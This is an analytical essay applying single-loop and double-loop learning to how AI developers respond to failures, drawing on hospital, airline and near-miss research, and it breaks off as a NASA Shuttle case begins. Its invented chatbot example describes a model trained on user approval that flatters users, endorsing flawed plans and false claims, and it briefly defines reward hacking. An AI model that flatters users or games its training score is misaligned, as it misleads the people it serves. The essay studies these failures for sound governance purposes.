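# Single-loop and double-loop learning in AI developers' responses to failures

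## The two kinds of learning and what counts as a premise at an AI company

Single-loop and double-loop learning are two ways an organization can correct an error. In single-loop learning, people change what they do but keep the goals, limits and assumptions that led them to do it. In double-loop learning, they also revise some of those goals, limits or assumptions. Chris Argyris and the philosopher Donald Schön developed the distinction in the 1970s, and management scholars still cite it often.

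The distinction matters for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which release AI systems whose behavior they cannot fully predict. They justify this partly by saying that they will find and correct problems. That may mean only that engineers will repair each fault as it appears, or it may also mean that the company's leaders will revise how they train, test and release their systems when a fault shows that their thinking was wrong. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart for a long time, because both begin with a repair.

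### Errors, thermostats and theories of action

Argyris and Schön define error as a mismatch between what people expected an action to bring about and what it did bring about, and learning as detecting and correcting such mismatches. Their usual example is a thermostat. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris 1982, first published in 1977) describes one set to keep a room at 68 degrees. It turns the heat on or off as the room cools or warms, but never changes the setting. This is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would require the thermostat to question the setting itself, which no ordinary thermostat can do.

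Argyris then turns to a budgetary control system, where people can get in the way of correcting errors. Suppose a department misses its targets. If someone can fix the cause without questioning the objectives behind the budget or anyone's competence or loyalty, they very likely will. If the objectives need a second look, or somebody will get into trouble, people will find the error much harder even to identify. Argyris thought that the overwhelming majority of learning in organizations was single-loop, and that information systems, quality controls and the audits of those quality controls all served it.

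In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, the opening chapter of *Organizational learning II* (1996), Argyris and Schön argue that a theory of action lies behind any regular practice. Its general form is: in situation S, to produce consequence C, do A. The theory also includes the values that make C worth having and the assumptions, or "model of the world", that make it plausible that A will produce C. Workers at a sugar refinery may be unable to explain why they grow, harvest and refine cane as they do, but an observer can work out the reasons from their routines.

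People often explain or justify their conduct with a different theory from the one they act on. Argyris and Schön call the first their espoused theory and the second their theory-in-use. The education site infed, in its profile *Chris Argyris*, quotes the pair's 1974 book on the contrast and gives the example of a professional who rushes out of the office, citing a "crisis" with a client, when in fact the paperwork had become boring. An organization's policy statements, organization charts and job descriptions usually record the espoused theory. An observer has to infer the theory-in-use from patterns of behavior, and Argyris and Schön treat any account of it as a hypothesis to test against more behavior. A published safety policy is therefore evidence of an AI company's espoused theory, while evidence of its theory-in-use comes from what its staff did at, say, the last three launches.

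The 1974 book also supplied the term "governing variables" for the dimensions that people try to keep within acceptable limits. An action tends to affect several of them, so there is usually a trade-off.

Argyris and Schön argue that an organization learns when individuals learn on its behalf. Those individuals must be acting as its agents, under its rules for making decisions, and what they learn must end up somewhere that outlasts them, such as files, procedures, plans or the shared understanding of the staff. An insight doesn't count if it never changes practice, or if it changes practice for a while and then leaves with the person who had it. An organization can also know less than its members do. Where a mistake has become "too big to admit", the organization may carry on with a course of action that every member thinks foolhardy.

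The image of two loops came from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked what a system needs, at a minimum, to adapt and so improve its chance of survival. *Design for a Self-Regenerating Organization* summarizes his answer as at least two feedback loops. The first operates within each reaction and keeps the system's essential variables inside their normal limits. The second changes the parameters under which the first works, as when somebody sets a thermostat to a new temperature. Argyris and Schön credit Ashby in a footnote, but they ask for more than his mechanism provides. They do not call it learning when one faction in a firm overpowers another and changes the setting, or when the two compromise because neither can win. They require the members to inquire into why they held the old setting.

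Argyris and Schön doubted that most people could manage double-loop learning, and they explained why by describing two patterns of conduct. In Model I, people try to achieve the purpose as they define it, win, suppress negative feelings and appear rational. They do this by controlling the situation alone and saving face, for instance by leaving awkward facts unmentioned. Few ideas are tested publicly under these conditions, so people can correct errors within the existing framework but seldom examine the framework itself. In Model II, people put valid information, free and informed choice and personal commitment first. They share control, state their reasoning and invite others to test it. Argyris reported that nearly everyone he studied acted on Model I, though most of them espoused Model II. According to the infed profile, Argyris and his associates did the vast bulk of the research on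 the two models themselves, which is a reason for caution. Still, the account explains how defensive routines, the habits that spare people embarrassment or threat, can keep a premise out of discussion even where everyone claims to welcome criticism.

### What has to change

Argyris and Schön defined double-loop learning more broadly in 1978 than in 1996. In their 1978 book, they said that it modifies an organization's "underlying norms, policies and objectives". A rule about when to release a product is a policy, so changing it would count. In the 1996 wording, single-loop learning "changes strategies of action or assumptions underlying strategies" while the values stay the same, and double-loop learning requires a change in the values. Read strictly, this means that managers could discard a mistaken belief on which they had built their whole business and still have done only single-loop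 learning, if their values stayed the same.

Most later writers have not followed the 1996 text on this point. *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts* (Caceres Auqui and Furlan, 2023) reviews 128 studies of double-loop learning from 1974 to 2021, and defines governing variables as values, beliefs or assumptions that actually drive people's actions. Of the 24 articles that mainly try to define double-loop learning, 14 require a change in both thinking and behavior, eight require only a change in thinking, and two look only at behavior. Caceres Auqui and Furlan reject the thinking-only definition because people's claims about their own beliefs are a poor guide to what they do, and the behavior-only definition because a new procedure need not come from a new belief.

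For AI companies the broader usage is more practical. A developer's ultimate goals, such as building useful systems and avoiding disasters, are so general that hardly any failure would lead anyone to give them up. A belief such as "a model under internal test cannot affect anything outside the building" is specific, and if it proves false, dozens of decisions have to be reconsidered. The strict wording would class revising that belief with fixing a typing error. A governing premise is therefore defined here as a goal, limit or standing assumption from which an organization derives its decisions. Single-loop learning corrects an error by changing actions while the governing premises stay the same, and double-loop learning corrects it by revising one or more of them. Under this definition, people can keep revising assumptions without ever asking whether their goals are good, which is the question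 Argyris and Schön wanted a term for. So in any particular case it helps to say whether a goal, a limit or an assumption changed.

A little notation makes this easier. Let *g* stand for the goals and limits: which outcomes are good, and which must not happen. Let *m* stand for the model of how the system behaves, meaning the standing assumptions about which actions lead to which results. Let *x* be the latest observations and *a* the action. People derive the action from the other three:

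*a* = f(*g*, *m*, *x*)

For the thermostat, *g* is 68 degrees, *m* is the built-in assumption that running the furnace warms the room, *x* is the current reading and *a* is "on" or "off". We also need a rule, *e*, for what counts as an error. It compares what happened with what people had reason to expect given *g* and *m*.

In single-loop learning, new observations *x*′ arrive and the action becomes *a*′ = f(*g*, *m*, *x*′), while *g*, *m* and *e* stay the same. Single-loop learning requires *x*, because a fixed goal and a fixed model would otherwise always yield the same action. In double-loop learning, at least one of *g*, *m* and *e* changes, and the new action follows from the revised set. Under the strict 1996 wording, double-loop learning covers only changes in *g*, or at most changes in *g* and in the criteria of good performance that *e* contains.

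The difference between *x* and *m* is scope. The failure of a particular filter on Tuesday is an observation (*x*), while the belief that filters of this type catch nearly everything is a standing assumption (*m*), which people rely on from case to case without checking it each time. The error rule has its own letter because a bad rule can hide every other fault. If a builder mounts a thermostat directly above a radiator, it may read 68 while the far side of the room is at 60. The far side is much too cold, but the thermostat registers no error, and switching the furnace on and off won't reveal the problem.

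### An invented example: the chatbot that flatters

The same thing can happen to a company with a chatbot. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Developers then usually add training by reward, in which people or other programs score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Because the score only approximates what the developer wants, a model can learn to earn high scores in ways its developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Before releasing the model to customers, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. It also adds safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests, monitoring, and limits on which other computers the model can reach.

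Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot whenever a larger share of users approve of its answers than of the current version's. The figures here are invented. Version 1, the current version, has 78 percent approval. Version 2, trained further on users' approval, reaches 82 percent, so the company releases it. Within two weeks, people complain that the chatbot praises business plans with obvious flaws. Staff check and find that version 2 endorses flawed plans 30 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for version 1. They restore version 1 and retrain version 2 on several thousand examples in which the good answer points out the flaw. The retrained version, 2.1, endorses flawed plans only 9 percent of the time. Its approval is 80 percent, still higher than version 1's, so the company releases it.

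That was competent single-loop learning. Complaints gave the developer new observations, and it changed its action. It kept its belief that users approve of the answers that serve them, and it kept the release rule that rests on that belief. Nobody had asked whether the chatbot flatters people about anything besides business plans.

Some months later an employee does ask that question, and the company finds that version 2.1 agrees with users' false factual claims 25 percent of the time. In a follow-up survey, only 58 percent of users who rated one of its answers still call the answer useful a month later, compared with 64 percent for version 1, so usefulness fell even though approval rose. The company stops using approval to decide releases and adopts a different rule. A new version must go along with flawed plans no more than 10 percent of the time and with false claims no more than 10 percent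 of the time, and its usefulness after a month must be at least as high as that of the version in service.

| Version | Approval | Agrees with flawed plan | Agrees with false claim | Useful after a month | Compared with | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 12% | 11% | 64% | – | in service | – |
| 2 | 82% | 30% | 27% | 55% | version 1 | release | hold back |
| 2.1 | 80% | 9% | 25% | 58% | version 1 | release | hold back |
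| 3 | 79% | 8% | 7% | 67% | version 2.1 | hold back | release |

The two rules disagree about every candidate. Version 3 is the one the old rule would have kept from the public, though it is the best of the four by every measure except approval. Here *m* has changed because the staff no longer assume that approval tracks usefulness. This also changes *e*, since a rise in flattery now counts as an error even when approval rises.

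The company wanted useful answers at the start and still wants them at the end, so a strict reader of the 1996 definition could say that *g* never changed and the whole episode was single-loop. Another reader could reply that the same chapter describes a kind of inquiry that restructures the "values and criteria" by which an organization defines improved performance, and that a release rule is such a criterion. The text supports either reading, which is a good reason for the broader usage. If candid answers turned out to lose the company 2 percent of its subscribers and its leaders decided to accept the loss, they would be giving honesty more weight relative to growth. That would be a clear change in *g*, and the 1978 book expressly counts "new priorities and weightings of norms" as double-loop learning.

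The new rule may also exist only on paper. If a rival launches an impressive product and managers respond by releasing a version with 84 percent approval and 19 percent agreement with false claims, then the belief in approval was still their theory-in-use and they only espoused the rule. Telling an espoused rule from a theory-in-use takes evidence about what the old premise was, what the company gives up by following the new one, and whether managers keep to it under pressure.

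### Premises that a developer may hold

AI developers hold many premises, most of which never appear in a formal document. The five below come up often and are listed with the decisions they support.

- Internal tests need fewer safeguards than released products. If only employees can use a model, the reasoning goes, its mistakes stay inside. Staff who accept this will switch off filters to measure what a model can do at full strength, and will put their best monitoring on the public service.
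- Releasing systems in steps, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response is safer than long development out of sight. This is the premise of iterative deployment. It contains a further assumption, that the harm done at each step will be small enough to notice and to repair.
- A model that behaves well in evaluations will behave well in use.
- High scores in training show that a model is doing what people want. The invented company held a version of this one, with users' approval as the score.
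- If a careful company slows down, less careful rivals will take the lead, so that slowing down makes nobody safer. This premise is about other companies and not about any model, and it can override the other four.

Nearly all of these belong to *m*, and the limits in *g* lie behind them. None is foolish, but each could be true of one generation of systems and false of the next, which makes them dangerous in a way that a plain mistake is not. Argyris and Schön use the organization theorist James March's term "competence traps" for cases where a pattern of thought that once brought success persists after conditions have changed. They name General Motors, IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation as firms that kept a successful strategy after it had stopped working.

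### Three cautions

Whether learning is single-loop or double-loop depends on which premise one names. To the engineer who runs the user trials in the invented company, the release rule is a given, so a new rule overturns a premise. The executive who wrote the rule chose it as an action, based on a belief about approval, and might see rewriting it as a routine adjustment. The formula applies at every level of the company, and one level's *a* is part of the *g* or the *m* of the level below. Argyris and Schön make a similar point about large organizations, which they see as a ladder running from individuals through groups and departments to the whole organization. A bank that introduces just-in-time paper processing in one division may begin with a single-loop improvement there and end by changing the standards by which it judges all its divisions. They also separate core norms, whose revision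 forces changes nearly everywhere, from peripheral ones, such as a particular standard of product quality, that can change without disturbing much else. The statement that a company "engaged in double-loop learning" is therefore incomplete without the premise and the level at which people held it.

Single-loop correction is often the right response. If a filter misses a dangerous request because the user wrote it in Portuguese, and the developer's other filters work as it assumed they would, the developer should fix the Portuguese filter. Argyris and Schön say that single-loop learning is sufficient where people can correct the error within constant values and norms. An error is also a departure from what *g* and *m* led people to expect, so a company that rewrote both after every surprise would soon have no settled expectations to compare results with. Even an apparent clash of premises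 can sometimes be resolved without changing them. In the chapter's longest example, a chemical firm sets up a research division in order to grow, but the division's inventions threaten the predictable operations that managers also prize. The managers may have to rethink one of these norms. But they may also find a kind of research that fits the existing business and still delivers the growth, which Argyris and Schön call a single-loop solution to what had looked like a double-loop problem.

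A revised premise can be worse than the one it replaces. "Double-loop" describes how deep a change went, not whether it was an improvement. Argyris and Schön write that only a critique of the particular change, and of the inquiry that led to it, can show whether the new values are desirable. They also warn about what March called superstitious learning, in which people assume that one event caused another because it came first, as when managers credit a new policy with profits that a better market produced. An AI company could easily make this mistake. For example, under time pressure it might skip its usual month of testing before two launches in a row, and when nothing went wrong, its leaders might conclude that the month was never necessary. They would have revised a standing assumption in response to experience, but the two launches may have been lucky. Faster patching after later launches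 would not correct the mistaken premise, so someone would have to reconsider whether the month of testing is needed.

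## Why organizations seldom revise their premises: field studies, statistics and experiments

Argyris thought that organizations seldom revise their premises because people avoid subjects that might embarrass them or their superiors. Other researchers have proposed more ordinary reasons: workers may patch a fault so well that nobody looks for its source, investigators may settle for blaming whoever was nearest the accident, and managers may mistake a lucky escape for a success. The evidence comes from training sessions, hospital wards, accident records and laboratory scenarios, and only a small part of it concerns premises rather than errors in general.

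### Subjects that nobody raises

In Argyris's account, a defensive routine starts when someone avoids an awkward subject. Admitting this would be awkward too, so the person covers it up. Colleagues do the same, and newcomers pick up the habit from them. In the passages that Caceres Auqui and Furlan quote, Argyris describes a circular process in which individuals' evasions add up to an organization's evasions, from which individuals in turn learn to evade. He attributed the routines to the organization rather than to anyone's character, because people with very different personalities behaved alike and the routines persisted after staff left.

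Suppose a plant manager tells supervisors to stop the production line whenever they have a safety concern, but also not to miss this quarter's output target. The supervisors see that the instructions conflict. Saying so would imply that the manager had not thought the matter through or did not mean the part about safety, so they keep quiet and stop the line only in weeks when output is ahead. At the monthly meeting, nobody mentions the conflict or the fact that they are all avoiding it. Argyris called such subjects undiscussable, and added that people cannot discuss the fact that they are undiscussable either. The plant may go on repairing guards and replacing warning signs for years without anyone questioning the premise that output comes first.

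Argyris gathered his evidence mainly by watching people talk. In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991), he argued that people answering a questionnaire about the values behind their actions will describe their espoused theory, and that a little observation shows how far they depart from it. He and Schön therefore began an intervention by observing and interviewing the participants and showing them the resulting diagnosis. Each participant then wrote up a difficult conversation in two columns, one for what people said and the other for what the participant had thought but not said. After that, the participants practiced behaving differently. The 1991 article is mostly about management consultants, who were well educated and used to succeeding. When discussing their own part in a disappointing project, they tended to blame the client or their managers. Argyris attributed this to their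 lack of practice in learning from failure, since they had seldom failed.

This material describes the mechanism well, but it is weak evidence of how often organizations revise a premise when they have reason to. Argyris's report that nearly everyone he studied acted on Model I concerns how people behaved in difficult conversations. Argyris and his colleagues also devised the categories, ran the sessions and interpreted the results. A participant who rejected the diagnosis might have been defensive or might have been right, and an outsider has little way to tell which. The management scholar Raanan Lipshitz, whom Caceres Auqui and Furlan cite, noted that Argyris and Schön described only partial successes in moving people from Model I to Model II and offered no step-by-step procedure.

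Other researchers have tried to bring about double-loop learning, and their results do not depend on Argyris's judgment. Caceres Auqui and Furlan describe an attempt by Vashdi and colleagues (2007) to adapt the Israel Air Force's briefings and debriefings for surgical teams. Air force participants correct the errors of a particular mission and also examine the assumptions in the system that led to them. The surgical teams mostly just corrected errors. The researchers thought one main obstacle was that the protocol did not normally require anyone to report the findings to the hospital's executives. Hardless and colleagues (2005) used role-playing and group reflection to get people to reconsider how they managed projects. They saw very little change in practice, and concluded that they should have involved leaders with the power to make significant changes.

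Both studies suggest that embarrassment may not be the main obstacle. A surgical team may discuss a bad premise openly and still be unable to revise it because someone outside the team controls it. The supervisors in the invented plant would have the same problem if they spoke up but headquarters had set the output target.

### Repairs that work too well

People may behave differently in the middle of a shift than in an artificial training session. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours. They chose all but the first hospital for its reputation for excellent nursing, to learn how good hospitals handled failures. They then interviewed 12 nurses.

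They saw 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for a colonoscopy she did not need. The other 166 were what Tucker and Edmondson call problems, meaning that something a nurse needed was missing, broken, wrong or late, or something interfered with the task. In 93 percent of these cases, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One night nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, including several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and a fix like this gives whoever supplies the ward no reason to think anything went wrong.

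Only 7 percent of the nurses' responses went beyond the immediate fix, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted anything that drew attention to the failure, whether or not anybody traced its cause. For example, a nurse on a cancer ward received a two-year-old from intensive care who was still asleep on a specialized bed that that unit needed back. She returned the bed, then called the intensive care manager to explain what had happened, so that the manager could speak to the new nurse who had made the mistake. She began the call by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

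Tucker and Edmondson rule out laziness as the explanation, because nine of the ten nurses they watched for a whole shift stayed on afterwards, for an average of 45 minutes without pay, to finish caring for their patients. The problems were also not technically difficult. Tucker and Edmondson blame three features of hospitals that look like virtues. Hospitals teach nurses to take personal responsibility for solving problems as they arise, staff wards with no time to spare, and "empower" units to run without a manager close at hand. A manager could take up a problem with another department when a busy nurse could not.

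These features also reinforce one another. Coping with failures took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift, which left less time to look into causes. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed it said they felt gratified when they got around an obstacle. The same obstacle then came back, and over the years the extra work wore people out and made them even less likely to look into causes. One nurse said that colleagues on her floor used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

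These findings also give Argyris some support. In 42 percent of cases the nurses turned to people they were close to, even when someone else was better placed to correct the problem. Tucker and Edmondson think this protected a nurse's reputation for competence and postponed encounters with bad-tempered doctors and managers. Most of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone.

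All three features are governing premises in the sense used here. Hospitals base their training, praise and staffing on the assumption that "a good nurse deals with it herself". This assumption also hides the evidence that could show it is wrong, because the better nurses cope, the fewer problems their managers hear about.

But the 7 percent measures only whether anyone passed on information that might have led to a revision, which is a step before double-loop learning. If the nurse who ran out of linen had told the supply department, and the department had sent more each evening, the hospital would have corrected the cause of the shortage without changing any premise. The 7 percent also represents only about a dozen events, and more than a third of the observation time came from one intensive care unit in a 47-bed hospital. If a hospital's board had spent that year rethinking its staffing,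 observers on the wards would have missed it.

### Falling accident rates

Another line of research uses accident records, which cover many more organizations over a much longer time. It can test whether blame keeps organizations from revising their premises. Edmondson, as quoted in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a paper on statistical methods, has asked executives how many of their organizations' failures are truly blameworthy. They usually say 2 to 5 percent. When she asks how many are treated as blameworthy, they say 70 to 90 percent. People who think a careless employee caused an accident can discipline or replace the employee and consider the matter closed.

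Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether airlines are more likely to look beyond individual error when their accidents have varied causes. Investigators have little reason to look further when a flight attendant is hurt in turbulence because she did not sit down, as happened on a Delta flight in 1995. A 1997 Southwest accident was harder to blame on one person. The engine sucked in birds, the pilot rejected the takeoff improperly, a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, consulting the other attendants or locating the suspected fire, and the airline had not given all its crew members joint training.

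The data cover 310 American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Together they had 1,346 accidents (events involving death, serious injury or substantial damage) and incidents (lesser events that affected safety or could have). Two coders sorted the causes in the official reports into 23 categories. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured the variety of causes with an entropy index:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

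Here *pᵢ* is the share of causes that fall into category *i*. An accident with one cause scores 0. Two mechanical faults and a pilot error score 0.64, while one mechanical fault, one pilot error and one maintenance error score 1.10, because the causes are spread more evenly across categories. The researchers calculated the index within each event and also across all of an airline's events in a year. They used the previous three years and gave the most recent year the most weight.

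Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents later, after controlling for the airline's size, age, profits and number of earlier events. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety across events with 1.66 fewer. These are large differences, since the average rate was about 4.1. Greater variety was also associated with fewer pilot errors. Having had many errors of one kind did not reduce later errors of that kind, except in accidents with a single cause.

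Airlines that flew one or a few types of aircraft gained from the variety of their own mishaps, but the largest carriers, with their mixed fleets, did not. The large carriers' mishap rates fell as the whole industry accumulated experience, which may reflect better technology and tighter regulation. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that large, complex organizations already have too much diverse information to use it well, and that their investigations may protect powerful people.

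One airline executive told the researchers about a case that came close to double-loop learning. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and the ice caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace the drive covers on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. Because the accidents looked so different, the airline searched for something they had in common, and found that its culture put great weight on departing on time. The pilot and the mechanics had both been in a hurry. In the earlier notation, the investigators had traced two bad actions to a goal in *g*. The executive's story ends with that discovery, but double-loop learning would also require revising the goal.

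The statistics cannot show how often other airlines got even that far. Suppose an airline has six events per 100,000 departures, two of them because crews are rushing. It could bring the rate down to four by adding a de-icing checklist and a second inspection of the engine covers, or by no longer ranking its station managers by punctuality. Better weather radar might have the same effect without the airline learning anything. Only ending the ranking would revise a goal, but the rate would be the same in all three cases. Outsiders face the same uncertainty when an AI developer reports fewer harmful answers after each update.

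Recorded rates may also rise when an organization becomes more willing to learn, because leaders who want to hear about minor incidents will probably hear about more of them. Reported incidents increased substantially after the Federal Aviation Administration began computerized surveillance in 1984, but this does not mean that flying had become more dangerous. Reporting practices could also explain part of the fall in pilot errors. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that pilots may have made fewer mistakes, or that investigators may have become less inclined to blame them.

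Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), compared what organizations that launch rockets learned from their failures and from their successes. They learned more from failures, and that knowledge faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure. Failures in this industry are conspicuous and hard to conceal, as the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out, so defensive routines may have less effect there. But the study again measured learning by the chance of success on later launches, which engineers could improve by replacing a faulty valve design while everyone kept the assumptions about testing that had let the faulty valve through.

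These improvements may also not have been learning of any kind. Researchers often estimate the chance of failure from running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests this method on simulated records of 1,000 attempts, in which every attempt had a 1 percent chance of failing regardless of earlier outcomes. Although there was nothing to learn in these data, the method yielded "significant" learning from failure in most of the simulations.

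The reason becomes clear when a record is divided into stretches, with a new stretch starting after each failure. Every stretch except perhaps the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, so within a stretch, failure always comes when the total of successes is at its highest. The regression therefore associates more successes with a higher risk of failure. Because the overall failure rate is not rising, the regression has to offset this by associating each past failure with a lower risk, which looks just like learning from failure. The running totals also behave like a random walk, so the usual thresholds for statistical significance do not apply.

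The paper also examines liver transplants in the United States. Applied to real patients' records, the usual method suggested that transplant centers learned from deaths. But when the researchers assigned the deaths at random, the apparent learning was about twice as strong as in the real records. A simpler method, which looked only at whether the previous patient at the same center had died within a day, showed no sign of improvement. After such a death, the next patient was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day, against a base rate of about 1 percent, though the margin of error was wide.

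This criticism does not refute the airline and launch studies, as the paper acknowledges, but it weakens them to different degrees. The launch study used the two running totals, so the criticism applies to it directly. The main airline finding is about the variety of causes, not the number of accidents, and it uses a three-year window much like the one the critics recommend. However, variety is closely correlated with the number of accidents (0.82), so separating the two depends heavily on the statistical controls.

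### Lucky escapes

An organization may also fail to revise a premise because nothing seems to have gone wrong. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in experiments on near misses, events that would have been disasters but for luck. Participants read about a manager who made the same decisions in every version of the story, but whose project succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to choose a risky option than people who did not.

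In the notation, the fault lies in *e*, the rule for what counts as an error. If the rule compares only the final outcome with the goal, a lucky escape counts as a success, and neither loop starts. But a good outcome may be very weak evidence that a premise is true. Suppose a chemical plant keeps running with a worn valve because its managers think the chance of a serious leak is 1 in 1,000 each week. After 20 weeks there has been no leak. If the managers are right, the chance of this is 98 percent. If the real risk is 1 in 50 a week, the chance is still 67 percent (0.98 to the power of 20). The clean record is therefore only weak evidence for the lower estimate, and managers who treat it as proof are likely to leave the next worn valve in place too. If the valve stuck halfway one night and there was no leak only because an operator happened to be standing beside it, that would be much better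 evidence, and it would favor the higher estimate.

These experiments are the only evidence in this section that held the decisions constant and varied the luck, so they can show that people misread near misses, which accident records cannot. However, the participants were individuals judging a short description, whereas organizations can set up departments to read such events differently. Airlines have done so to some extent, since an "incident" in the official records includes events that could have affected safety but did no serious harm. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with more varied incidents later had fewer of them, which suggests that a formal category for close calls may help.

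Other research on pilots is consistent with Argyris's argument. Morris and Moore (2000), whom Haunschild and Sullivan cite, found that private pilots tended to learn more from their experience with accidents than commercial pilots did. They attributed the difference to commercial pilots' accountability to supervisors. A pilot who must explain a mishap to a supervisor has a reason to find an explanation that does not reflect badly on anyone, especially the pilot.

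The organization theorist Sim Sitkin has argued that small failures are the best to learn from, because they show that something is wrong without provoking the defensive response that large failures do. But the hospital study shows that people can fix small failures quickly and forget them. Edmondson (2004), in *Learning from failure in health care*, says that few health care organizations learn systematically from failure, especially from small mistakes and problems. An organization may therefore forget the failures that give it the clearest information and investigate after disasters instead, when people have the most to hide.

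### Rare, or rarely measured?

Some studies have tried to count double-loop learning. Caceres Auqui and Furlan report that Mazur and colleagues (2012) classified 504 instances of employees trying to improve their work and considered only 26 of them (5 percent) double-loop. Stavropoulou and colleagues (2015) reviewed 35 papers on hospital incident-reporting systems. In 33 of them, the evidence showed only single-loop learning, such as direct improvements in a clinic, and there was no strong evidence that reporting had changed anyone's mindset.

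To judge whether such figures are evidence of failure, we need to know how many of the cases required a revised premise. Suppose that an organization has 100 failures in a year, 95 of them caused by missing parts, typing errors and broken machines, and five by a mistaken premise. If it revises the premise in four of those five cases, double-loop learning accounts for only 4 percent of its responses but occurs in 80 percent of the cases that needed it. None of these studies reports the second percentage. To calculate it, researchers would have to decide which failures were due to a mistaken premise, which is much harder than counting what people did.

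The measurements are also poor. Of the 128 studies that Caceres Auqui and Furlan reviewed, 45 mainly try to detect or measure double-loop learning. Of these, 24 rely entirely on surveys and eight entirely on interviews, while only five combine observation with either. The surveys typically ask people for their general impression of how their organization learns. By Argyris's own argument, this captures the espoused theory, and since most people espouse openness, surveys probably overstate how much double-loop learning there is. A separate problem is that 13 of the 45 studies treat better problem-solving or better root-cause analysis as evidence of double-loop learning. Caceres Auqui and Furlan object that these are ways of bringing about double-loop learning and do not show that it happened. For example, a team can trace a fault to a worn bearing without questioning any of the organization's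 premises.

Observational studies understate double-loop learning, unlike surveys, which overstate it. Caceres Auqui and Furlan find that interventions aimed at double-loop learning take 18 to 24 months, so a researcher who follows a nurse for a shift, or a team for a month, could easily miss the change. We can't tell from the combined literature which error is larger.

How common double-loop learning appears to be also depends on how researchers define it. In some of the reviewed studies, researchers counted it as double-loop learning when managers changed their minds while building a simulation of their business or comparing their sales forecasts with those of a machine-learning model. By that definition, double-loop learning may be fairly common. It will be less common if the new belief must also change what people do, and rarer still if people must revise their values, as Argyris and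 Schön required in 1996. Two groups of researchers could therefore watch the same managers and disagree about whether double-loop learning is rare.

Critics disagree about what is to blame for this confusion. Lipshitz wrote that people often cite Argyris and Schön's work but seldom follow or fully understand it. Caceres Auqui and Furlan also think later researchers lost sight of the original idea, and they urge a return to direct observation. Other scholars in their review find the original writings complex, or even exhausting. The concept itself may also be at fault. Argyris and Schön changed its definition, and they left open how a researcher should decide which of an organization's many assumptions are the governing ones, which closer observation will not settle.

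The review also cannot show whether Argyris was right about the causes. Caceres Auqui and Furlan excluded everything written by Argyris or Schön from their search and sorted the remaining studies by hand, which they admit is subjective. They report that defensive reasoning is the barrier researchers name most often, but many of those researchers started from Argyris's theory, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The same applies to *Apprendimento a doppio ciclo e routine difensive* (Auqui Caceres, 2023), a doctoral thesis by the review's first author, whose surnames are reversed there. It argues that people can be very skilled at defensive routines, and that double-loop learning is extremely difficult where everyone takes such routines for granted.

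The best evidence that double-loop learning is rare comes from interventions in which researchers tried to produce it, sometimes for a year or more, and would presumably have been glad to report success. Caceres Auqui and Furlan conclude that such interventions are seldom effective. They think one reason is neglect of the setting, such as whether people have time, whether leaders take part, and whether there is a room in which everyone can meet. Double-loop learning is therefore hard to bring about through a training program, but these studies don't establish how often organizations revise a premise without one, after a frightening failure or at a regulator's insistence.

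There is fairly good evidence that people at work usually repair a fault and move on. Researchers have done very little direct testing of the stronger claim that organizations keep their premises even when a failure has shown those premises to be wrong. To test it, a researcher would have to write down an organization's premises before the failure, decide which of them the failure contradicted, and then follow the organization long enough to see what it did when keeping to the new premise became difficult.

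## How to tell a changed premise from a changed output

To see whether an organization has revised a premise after a failure, an observer needs records from before the failure and from long after it. NASA and the US Navy left both. NASA redesigned part of the Space Shuttle and reorganized its management after losing Challenger in 1986, and then lost Columbia in 2003. The Navy changed how it certifies submarines after the Thresher sank in 1963, and 40 years later it had not lost a submarine certified under the new program. This report's comparison of the two cases suggests six tests of a changed premise, which neither the investigators nor the Navy proposed.

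### The Shuttle after Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, had eroded on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for, but managers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer had come to treat the erosion as an acceptable risk. A presidential commission led by William Rogers also blamed the pressure to fly more often. It found that NASA had made the manufacturer prove that the launch was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

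NASA spent 32 months redesigning and testing the boosters. It moved the program's management to its headquarters and set up a safety office there. When flights resumed in 1988, Richard Truly, the head of its space flight office, said that NASA would always have to treat the Shuttle "like an R&D test program" and should never have called it operational.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident, although an observer in 1988 could reasonably have concluded that its premises had changed. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external propellant tank and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up on its way home, killing the crew of seven.

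### How the Board established that

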